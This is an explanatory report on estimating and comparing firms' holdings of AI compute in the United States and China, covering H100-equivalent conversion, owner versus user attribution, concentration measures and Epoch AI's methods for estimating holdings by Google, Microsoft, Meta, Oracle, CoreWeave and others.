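# How AI compute is divided among firms in the United States and China

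## What does it mean for a firm to hold a share of a country's AI compute?

AI compute is the computing power used to develop artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Almost all of it comes from accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model is mostly large tables of numbers, and training it or getting an answer from it requires multiplying and adding those numbers a vast number of times. An accelerator does many of these operations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks how much compute exists and who has it, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Each draws around 1,000 watts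 at full load, and Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022.

Few firms can afford such chips by the hundred thousand, so a small number tend to hold most of a country's stock. The split matters because two countries with equal totals can differ a good deal in their largest single holding, which shows how much compute one developer could use without pooling chips with its rivals.

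### Adding up unlike chips

A plain count of chips says little, because one accelerator may do ten or fifteen times the arithmetic of another. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), taking Nvidia's H100 as the reference:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"8-bit" means that each number in the calculation takes up eight binary digits, a low precision that is good enough for much AI work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak 8-bit performance as 1,979 trillion operations per second. For chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance.

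Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's H20, which the company made for China under American export rules, is much slower than an H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts Chinese purchases at about 1.5 million H20s and converts them to only 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. A firm with one million TPUv7s would therefore have about ten times as much compute as a firm with 1.5 million H20s, despite having fewer chips.

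Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the H100 became the reference chip because it was once the most widely used AI chip, and because a number of familiar chips is easier to picture than a number of operations. Using a different reference chip would not change firms' shares, since it would scale every holding by the same factor. However, shares do depend on the decision to compare chips by peak arithmetic performance, which ignores memory and software and probably understates how well the H20 runs finished models.

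### Owner, user, location and headquarters

Suppose that Oracle, an American software and cloud company, owns an accelerator in a data center in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The example is realistic. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) credit Oracle's relationship with ByteDance with starting Johor's rise as an AI hub. Should the chip count as Oracle's compute or ByteDance's?

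| Question | Answer | Country that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Oracle | None yet: the answer is a firm |
| Where does the owner have its headquarters? | United States | United States |
| Who uses it? | ByteDance | China |
| Where does it stand? | Johor | Malaysia |

A headline about "China's compute" could include this chip or leave it out, and be right either way on its own terms.

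Epoch AI counts compute as owned by the firm that controls the hardware, even if another firm uses it. When a lab rents chips from a cloud company, they count as the cloud company's. Epoch AI applies this definition loosely, without a strict legal or financial test. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a Memphis-area data center run by Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, but Epoch AI counts all of its chips as xAI's.

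Used compute is the compute a developer runs its own research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer users) on, whether it owns or rents the chips. Some cases are debatable, such as whether OpenAI is using the chips when Microsoft serves an OpenAI model to Microsoft's customers. Adding owned and used compute together is a more serious problem because it can count chips twice. Anthropic rents chips from Google, so a total of Google's owned compute and Anthropic's used compute would count those chips twice.

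Counts by location assign compute to the country where the hardware is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about three-quarters of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. It noted that many of these machines are open to remote customers, so their location does not establish who uses them. Sometimes outsiders know little more than the location. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a campus in Johor and lists the owner of its chips as unknown. It estimates the campus's capacity at 584,000 H100e, based on satellite and drone images, company statements and similar evidence.

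Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives two figures that are easy to confuse. It reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The first figure covers chips in the United States, whoever owns them, while the second covers chips owned by the five companies, including those they keep in Europe or Asia.

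The difference between the counts matters more for China. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in the People's Republic, with a separate estimate for smuggled chips, but leaves out compute those companies rent from foreign clouds. Chips outside China that Chinese firms rent or reach remotely are usually called offshore compute. ChinaTalk includes them, and its central estimate for offshore compute, about 1 million H100e, is over a third of its total of 2.8 million.

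American export law now also treats these attributes separately. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. Under that test, Oracle could send its chip to Johor without a license. A second test in the rule, based on who rents the compute, requires a license for chips bound for any data center that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Oracle's contract with ByteDance could therefore trigger the license requirement, unless the work is exempt. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports one such exemption, for shopping and social media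 recommendation systems. If ByteDance wanted to buy the chip through a Malaysian subsidiary, an older license requirement would apply. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirms that a Chinese parent company is enough to require a license, wherever the subsidiary is.

### From a sale to a running chip

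Counts also differ in when they include a chip. A chip may be ordered long before it is delivered. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for a campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 chips of that generation were in place there by September 2025, and that the full 400,000 were still not there in April 2026.

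The next stage is the sale in the accounting sense. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a manufacturer that builds the chips into servers for someone else. The finished servers then have to reach their owner, who has to install them in a building with enough power. Installation alone can take weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had about 781,000 H100e deployed at the end of 2025, or about 852,000 counting chips it had bought but could not yet power.

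The gap is wider for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, assuming a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use. One quarter makes that much difference because sales have grown so fast that the newest chips are a large share of all those ever sold. The one-quarter lag is a guess, and Epoch AI's later work on labs allows for a lag of anywhere from half a quarter to two quarters.

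Firm-level shares have the same problem when the evidence for different firms comes from different stages. Epoch AI bases most of its estimates of holdings on sales, but it bases xAI's mainly on data center capacity already in operation, which it says usually understates what xAI owns at a given date. Chips in operation may also not be fully used. H100e measures the hardware's peak performance, and no public count shows how much of that performance each firm achieves.

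### The kinds of firm

The largest data center operators are called hyperscalers. In the United States they are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Most of them rent chips to outside customers, supply their own AI labs and run AI inside older products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it cannot rank these three uses by size. The mix varies by firm. Oracle mostly rents its chips out, while Meta has no cloud division and has itself rented from Google and CoreWeave.

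Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is by far the largest, and others include Nebius and Lambda. There are dozens more, many of them private, and they account for much of the compute that analysts cannot assign to a named owner.

Independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop models and rent nearly all of their hardware. A table of ownership would therefore show OpenAI with almost no compute, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks it among the largest users. For labs inside larger companies, ownership figures would overstate the compute available for training. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can use only part of their parent companies' enormous fleets, because the parents also run advertising systems and, in Google's case, serve cloud customers.

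xAI does not fit neatly anywhere. It began as a lab that owned most of its chips, merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026, and now belongs to a parent that rents some capacity to Anthropic and Google. Chinese firms fit the types loosely too. Alibaba and Baidu run clouds and house their own labs, much as Google does, and like Google they design accelerators.

### Measuring concentration

A firm's share is its holding in H100e divided by the total for all firms in the same count. The holding and the total must use the same definition. If ByteDance's holding includes the Johor chips, the Chinese total must also include every other Chinese firm's offshore chips, or ByteDance's share will be too high.

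Economists have standard ways of boiling a list of shares down to one number. The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest firms, so CR1 is the share of the biggest firm and CR4 the combined share of the biggest four. The Herfindahl index (HHI) takes in every firm. It squares each share, written as a fraction, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives large firms far more weight than small ones. The HHI is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten firms of equal size. One divided by the HHI is the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index.

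Take an invented country in which five firms own one million H100e.

| Firm | Holding (H100e) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 40% | 0.1600 |
| B | 250,000 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| C | 200,000 | 20% | 0.0400 |
| D | 100,000 | 10% | 0.0100 |
| E | 50,000 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.2750 |

The largest firm holds 40% of the compute (CR1), and the four largest together hold 95% (CR4). The HHI, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.275, which is the same concentration as about 3.6 equal-sized firms (1 ÷ 0.275). This effective number of firms is below five because A and B are much bigger than D and E.

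A second country might have half as much compute, with one firm owning 400,000 H100e and four others owning 25,000 each. CR4 is 95%, as in the first country, but CR1 is 80%, the HHI is 0.65, and the effective number of firms is only 1.5. The leading firm in each country has the same amount of hardware.

The answer also depends on whether one counts owners or users. If firm A in the first country rents half of its chips to an independent lab, the ownership table doesn't change. In a table of users, A and the lab have 20% each, and B becomes the largest with 25%. The HHI falls to 0.195, or about 5.1 effective firms, so compute looks much less concentrated even though the chips are the same.

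Unknown owners are another problem. Suppose C is a line marked "other" instead of a known firm. If one hidden company owns all of it, the HHI stays at 0.275. If thousands of tiny owners share it, C adds almost nothing and the index drops to about 0.235, which is 4.3 effective firms instead of 3.6. Real data have such a line, because Epoch AI has no full breakdown for roughly a quarter of the world's Nvidia compute.

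## How are American firms' chip holdings estimated?

American companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they own, so outsiders work backwards from what chipmakers sell. The most detailed public figures come from the model behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers purchases from 2022 to the end of 2025. For Nvidia chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, the model has four steps:

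1. Estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, from its revenue and prices.
2. Split Nvidia's revenue among its buyers.
3. Convert each buyer's share of revenue into chips, and the chips into H100e.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, to see how far the answer moves.

Most of the doubt about individual firms enters at the second step, because Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who bought what.

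### From revenue to chips sold

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. Epoch AI takes the compute revenue, subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, and allocates the rest to particular chips, mostly based on Nvidia's comments on earnings calls. It then divides each chip's revenue by its average price to get the number sold.

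Chip prices are uncertain because buyers negotiate them privately and some chips are sold inside complete servers, whose other parts also count toward Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI assumes that the H100 and H200, the main chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, sold for an average of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If all of it had come from Hoppers, Nvidia would have sold 4.1 million chips at the low price or 3.2 million at the high price.

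Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good check on these estimates. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper figures agree partly because Epoch AI raised its assumed prices when an earlier version of the model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Nvidia's figure, and Epoch AI has not resolved the difference.

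### How much goes to the hyperscalers

Nvidia's regulatory filings report the revenue shares of its largest customers but don't name them, and many are server manufacturers rather than the chips' final owners. Epoch AI instead relies on what Nvidia has told investors about categories of buyers.

| Quarter ending | Category and share of data center revenue | Firms probably included |
|---|---|---|
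| July 2024 | Cloud service providers, roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers, about 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers, just under 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers, about 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

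The five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue fell to "slightly over 50%" in the last row. The earlier rows also show about half, but they cover only cloud companies and leave out Meta. Meta accounts for a tenth or more of that revenue, so 50% for the four cloud companies implies about 60% for all five hyperscalers. Nvidia also said that its other customers had led growth in the quarter the last row covers.

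In May 2026 Nvidia began regularly reporting revenue from two categories of customers. Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) describes "Hyperscale" as public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and ACIE as AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* gives Hyperscale $38 billion and ACIE $37 billion for the quarter that ended in April, a nearly even split. For the July quarter, S&P Global (2026) reports $48.7 billion and $40.3 billion, which makes Hyperscale's share 55%. For the October quarter, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports $60.1 billion and $47.5 billion, which raises Hyperscale's share to 56%.

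The hyperscalers' apparent recovery may be mostly relabeling. In a blog post on the July quarter, Tunguz quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that Hyperscale revenue had grown 13% since the previous quarter and ACIE revenue 25%. Those growth rates imply April-quarter revenue of about $43 billion for Hyperscale and $32 billion for ACIE. The total matches the earlier April figures, so Nvidia seems to have moved customers who account for about $5 billion in quarterly revenue from ACIE to Hyperscale. On the revised basis, Hyperscale's share fell from 57% in the April quarter to 55% in the July quarter.

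The new figures also allow an estimate of Hyperscale's share in the October 2025 quarter, which Nvidia didn't give at the time. ACIE revenue in the October 2026 quarter was 195% higher than a year earlier, so it must have been about $16 billion in the October 2025 quarter. Nvidia reported $51.2 billion of data center revenue for that quarter, which leaves 69% for Hyperscale. Epoch AI's model, whose method dates from April 2026, gives its five hyperscalers 55% to 60% for most of 2025. Nvidia's category may include companies outside those five. If it doesn't, the model has given the hyperscalers too few chips in one of the largest quarters it covers.

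Nvidia uses the word "half" loosely. After the July quarter, Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...* that Kress had said buyers other than the hyperscalers made up about half of the business, although the published split put them at 45%. The older statements of "approximately 50%" could easily be off by five percentage points too.

### Dividing the hyperscalers' half

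To split this revenue among firms, Epoch AI uses estimates from financial and industry analysts. Omdia, a technology research firm, estimated how many Hopper chips each large buyer bought in 2024. It also counted large purchases by ByteDance and Tencent. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each buyer's share of Nvidia's total revenue.

| Buyer | Hopper chips in 2024 (Omdia) | Omdia's counts as shares of Nvidia's total revenue | Bloomberg's shares of total revenue, January 2025 | Epoch AI's share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's share, 2025 |
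|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | no figure | about 5% | 7–8% |

The fifth column is higher than the two before it because data center products brought in only about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Hyperscalers have little use for Nvidia's other products, such as gaming cards, so a 19% share of total revenue is equivalent to 21% to 22% of data center revenue.

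Omdia's and Bloomberg's estimates agree closely, but this is a somewhat weaker check than the table suggests, because Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts so that the five firms would add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to fit Bloomberg's. The agreement therefore confirms only the proportions between firms, above all that Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta.

Nvidia declined to comment on Omdia's figures, according to *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024). In January 2024, Meta said it would buy about 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia counted. That would have been about 12.5% of all the Hoppers in Epoch AI's sales estimate, compared with 8% using Omdia's count. But Meta never confirmed that it had carried out the plan.

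The evidence for 2023 is weaker still. Epoch AI applies the 2024 shares to 2023, with wider error ranges, and so again estimates that Microsoft received about twice as much as Meta. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an independent analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, starts from estimates that the two companies received 150,000 H100s each. The disagreement affects the current totals only slightly, because Nvidia has sold far more chips since then.

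### Checking the shares against capital spending

Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and Epoch AI had no new analyst estimates of firms' shares for 2025. It therefore looked at capital expenditure (capex), which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Hyperscalers report their capex every quarter but don't say how much of it buys AI chips. Epoch AI checked whether the Nvidia spending implied by a firm's share would be a believable part of that firm's capex.

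Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia's part of Meta's capex would have shrunk in a year when AI was presumably driving Meta's spending up. This reasoning can be roughly reproduced. Nvidia's data center revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 was $115.3 billion, and 11% of that is $12.7 billion, about a third of the $38 billion to $40 billion that Confino reports Meta expected to spend on capex in 2024. In the following fiscal year, Nvidia's data center revenue was about $194 billion and Meta's capex was $72 billion. An 11% share would then be $21 billion, or 30% of Meta's capex, and a 13% share would be $25 billion, or 35%.

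This adjustment is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Meta might have spent proportionately more on buildings or on other companies' chips that year. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both lower than the shares it adopted.

The estimate of Oracle's share relies even more on capex, since the only analyst estimate is Omdia's for 2024. Oracle's capex in the year to November 2025 was about $35 billion, half of Meta's, which would imply that Oracle accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI estimates 7–8%, because Oracle leases its data centers and says that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment. As a check, a share of that size means Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025. About half of them would have gone to the Abilene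 campus that serves OpenAI, which seems plausible because Abilene is Oracle's largest project and OpenAI is its largest cloud customer.

Capex is much less informative for Google and Amazon. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta, but some of that went to data centers for its own TPUs. The chips alone cost $12 billion to $13 billion, and the total with buildings, power and networking was probably several times that. Google could therefore easily have spent less than Meta on Nvidia, but the capex totals don't show how much less. Amazon also has a large custom chip program, and much of its capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

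Epoch AI has only loose limits on Amazon's and Google's shares of Nvidia's data center revenue. The Information, a technology news site, reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. That amount is about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for 2025, although customers delayed or canceled some of the orders. Epoch AI considers both 5% or less and 15% unlikely for either company. Its explanation of the final figures isn't quite consistent. It describes raising Amazon's share by a percentage point and lowering Google's by the same amount to reflect Bloomberg's latest figures, but then gives both about 9% and says that it treats them alike.

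### Correcting for the hyperscalers' discount

A firm that accounts for 21% of Nvidia's revenue will have slightly more than 21% of the chips if it pays less than other buyers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do.

Let P be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) per chip and everyone else pays P, so the average price is:

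average price = hP(1 − d) + (1 − h)P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips, because the price it really paid was P(1 − d). The correction is the ratio of the two prices:

correction = P(1 − hd) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

The full price cancels out. With h = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the correction is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With d = 0.10, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Hyperscalers therefore have 3% to 6% more chips than estimates based on their revenue shares, and other buyers, who pay full price, have 2.5% to 5% fewer.

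### Microsoft's holding by hand

In theory, one can estimate Microsoft's Nvidia holding from these figures. In Epoch AI's sales model, 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells went to customers outside China by the end of October 2025. Each Hopper counts as one H100e and each Blackwell as 2.5, based on Epoch AI's conversion of about 100,000 Blackwells at Abilene to 250,000 H100e.

- All chips: 4.3 million + (2.54 million × 2.5) = 10.65 million H100e
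- Microsoft's 21%: 2.24 million H100e
- With the discount correction: 2.3 to 2.4 million H100e

Epoch AI's published total for Microsoft at the end of 2025 is just under 3.5 million H100e, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The hand calculation is about 1.1 million lower.

Two missing months account for some of the difference. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 22% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, to about $62 billion, and November and December made up two-thirds of that quarter. At around $40,000 per Blackwell, those two months would have added about 2.2 million H100e to the world's stock. Epoch AI lowered every hyperscaler's share for that quarter so that the five together had 53%. That leaves Microsoft with roughly 19%, or a little over 0.4 million H100e.

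Another part comes from chip sales to China. The 21% is a share of all data center revenue, including revenue from the weaker chips that Nvidia made for Chinese buyers, which Microsoft has no need for. Those chips brought in about 13% of revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of the rest should have been closer to 24%. This adds more than 0.1 million H100e for the Hoppers alone.

That makes about 2.9 million. Network World's figure also includes a small amount of AMD hardware, and Microsoft has some Nvidia chips older than the Hoppers. If Huang's count of 3 million Blackwells is right and Epoch AI's later estimates moved toward it, Microsoft's total rises by another 0.25 million. These additions could plausibly close the gap, but both the inputs and the match are rough.

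### What the simulation adds

A single calculation like this doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are, so Epoch AI gives each input a range and uses Monte Carlo sampling. A computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the holding. The median of the results is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval.

An older, simpler Epoch AI model of sales up to mid-2024 shows why random draws are useful. It used ranges of 12% to 25% for the largest buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue and $20,000 to $40,000 for the price of an H100. Nvidia's revenue from such chips was about $80 billion, so the lowest share and highest price give 240,000 chips, while the highest share and lowest price give a million. Each extreme requires two unlikely values at once, which random draws seldom produce, so the 90% interval is narrower than this fourfold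 range. Epoch AI says that most intervals in its current sales data run from about two-thirds of the median to one and a half times it.

The uncertainty intervals for firms' holdings can overlap even when it is fairly clear which firm has more, because an error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales shifts every buyer's estimated holding in the same direction.

The intervals also do not cover ordinary mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not been properly subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

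### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Estimating holdings of custom chips doesn't require the second step, because Google owned every TPU through 2025 and Amazon every Trainium. It only requires an estimate of how many of each chip exist.

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles their physical design and production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google was by far the largest customer, so Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion. To get the number of chips, Epoch AI divides that spending by an estimated price per chip, since it has no list price. It estimates the price by adding up the cost of making each chip and applying an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ 0.4, or $2,500.

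For the TPUv7, this method gives a price of about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50% more chips. The estimate of total compute depends just as much on the mix of chip generations. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36% but its chip count by only 5%, mainly because it now assumed that Google had switched to newer models sooner. The revised estimate for the end of 2025 was almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

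Epoch AI first estimated Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips by estimating how many were at two large data center sites that serve Anthropic and guessing what fraction of all Trainium2s that was. This gave 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", so the first estimate was about 1.8 times that number. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number and leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

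Meta and Microsoft also design accelerators. Epoch AI leaves these chips out on the grounds that both companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. But Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own, so the estimate of its total is somewhat too low. The assumption that Google owns all TPUs also stops being accurate in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom.

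### AMD, xAI and CoreWeave

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, discloses less about its customers. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about 50% of AMD's leading chip, the MI300X, Microsoft 30%, and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI suspects that these shares are too high, since two buyers seldom take 80% of a product. It has no newer figures for 2025, so it lets Meta's share for that year vary from 30% to 60%. This wide range hardly affects the estimate of Meta's total, because AMD sells so little compared with Nvidia.

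The estimate for xAI is based on the capacity of its two big Memphis sites, Colossus 1 and 2, which had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. These sites hold nearly all of xAI's chips, so the estimate does not require scaling up from two sites to a whole fleet, which caused the trouble with Amazon's estimate. The only other xAI site that Epoch AI mentions, in Atlanta, reportedly has about 12,000 GPUs.

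CoreWeave is publicly traded and discloses far more about its chips than the hyperscalers do. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase of 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts works out to 1,472 watts per GPU. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and the servers and networking around it account for the rest.

During 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power, which grew by 490 megawatts to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated how many chips the added power supported. Newer chips need more electricity, about 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, including their surrounding equipment. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought Nvidia's models in the same proportions as the market outside China and installed them five weeks to three months later. This gives about 247,000 new GPUs and a total fleet of 781,000 H100e.

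The 90% interval on that total, 758,000 to 805,000, looks too narrow because it doesn't allow for CoreWeave having bought a different mix of chips from everyone else. The 490 megawatts would have added about 333,000 H100e if they had all gone to H100s, and about 590,000 if they had all gone to B200s. Epoch AI's figure for the additions is between 508,000 and 556,000, so it could be too high by more than it could be too low.

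Epoch AI also checked its estimate of the fleet against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed that customers rented 80% of the capacity, at $2 an hour for each Hopper and $3 for each Blackwell. The estimated fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Assuming 70% use would have given $4.3 billion, so the check can detect only large errors. A comparison with Abilene's compute per megawatt gives 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate.

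### Clusters, data centers and paid research

An alternative is to list individual machines or buildings and add up their chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* did this for large clusters, and Epoch AI keeps a similar list of data centers. Unlike sales figures, such lists can record where chips are and when they started running. But they are incomplete. Epoch AI says its list covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. A hyperscaler with chips spread over many ordinary sites will look smaller in such a list than a company like xAI with two enormous ones.

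Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs by the company that owns or operates them, and separates those already deployed from those being installed or only announced. It avoids double counting by crediting each cluster only to its operator, not its tenants. The charts leave out TPUs, and therefore most of Google's compute. They also count GPUs without converting them to H100e, so a Blackwell and a Hopper each count as one GPU.

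Industry research firms sell more detailed estimates to subscribers. Epoch AI uses only the figures that become public and warns that its work does not replace the paid estimates. Because it draws on figures from Omdia and Bloomberg, agreement between its shares and theirs is not independent confirmation. The latest buyer shares it had from either firm date from January 2025, before Nvidia sold most of the compute now in the estimates.

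## How is the American stock divided among its owners?

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's AI compute and nearly 50% more than Microsoft, the second-largest owner. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the seven American firms it tracks individually, plus a figure published by Tesla. Each firm's total includes the chips in its foreign data centers.

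| Owner | Holding (million H100e) | Main chips | Range (million H100e) | Share of American stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5.0 | TPU, some Nvidia | 3.1–4.5 for TPUs alone | 28–32% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | Nvidia, some AMD | 3.1–3.5 | 19–22% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | Nvidia, Trainium | 2.1–3.1 | 14–16% |
| Meta | about 2.3 | Nvidia, some AMD | 2.1–2.3 | 13–15% |
| Oracle | just over 1.0 | Nvidia, some AMD | 0.9–1.05 | 6–7% |
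| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Nvidia | 0.81–0.87 | 5% |
| xAI | 0.55 | Nvidia | none | 3% |
| Tesla | 0.12 | probably Nvidia | none | 1% |
| Unallocated | 0–2.2 | mostly Nvidia | – | 0–12% |
| Total | 15.8–18.0 | | | 100% |

The ranges for Google's TPUs and for CoreWeave are Epoch AI's 90% intervals. The other ranges are cruder and show what each firm would own if its share of Nvidia's 2025 sales were another value supported by some evidence: 18% instead of 21% for Microsoft, 11% instead of 13% for Meta, 6% instead of 7–8% for Oracle, and anywhere from 5% to 15% for Amazon. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of each holding depends on that year's share. Using the lower share for Microsoft reduces its holding by about 0.33 million H100e (3.5 million × ⅔ × 3/21). The cruder ranges account only for uncertainty in the 2025 share, so the full uncertainty is wider.

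Google's first place looks safe. Even if its TPUs were at the bottom of their interval and it received 5% of Nvidia's 2025 sales instead of 9%, it would have just under 4 million H100e, more than the central estimate for Microsoft. Amazon and Meta are too close to rank, especially because the estimates leave out Meta's own chips. Oracle's lead over CoreWeave is also small, and would shrink to about 50,000 H100e if Oracle's share were 6%.

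### Google and the big Nvidia buyers

Google is the only hyperscaler that gets most of its compute from its own chips. Its TPUs provide about three-quarters of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. The TPUs also explain how Google could own more compute than Microsoft while spending less.

| Firm | Capex in 2025 | Holding at end of 2025 (million H100e) | Capex per H100e held |
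|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $110 billion | 3.5 | $32,000 |
| Google | about $90 billion | 5.0 | $18,000 |
| Meta | $72 billion | 2.3 | $31,000 |
| Oracle | about $35 billion | 1.05 | $33,000 |

The last column divides one year's spending on everything by chips bought over several years, so it is not a price. The three firms that rely on Nvidia have nearly equal figures, and Google's is little more than half of theirs. Those three figures are close partly because Epoch AI chose the firms' 2025 shares of Nvidia's sales to fit a capex ratio of roughly 3:2:1, according to its *Methodology*. Google's low figure is more informative. A TPUv7 costs Google about $12,000 and counts as 2.3 H100e, or $5,200 per H100e, while a Blackwell costs $40,000 and counts as 2.5 H100e, or $16,000 per H100e.

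Google still buys from Nvidia despite this price advantage, partly because many cloud customers want Nvidia chips and partly because Google can't get enough TPUs. Epoch AI quotes an industry analyst who says Google has to deploy large numbers of GPUs to fill its data centers. In August 2024 Google had 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s on order, worth about $15 billion.

Microsoft makes too few accelerators of its own to have such an alternative. Almost all of its holding therefore comes from Nvidia, and estimates of it rest almost entirely on one number, the 21% share of Nvidia's data center revenue. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The table counts those chips as the neoclouds', so it understates the size of Microsoft's cloud business.

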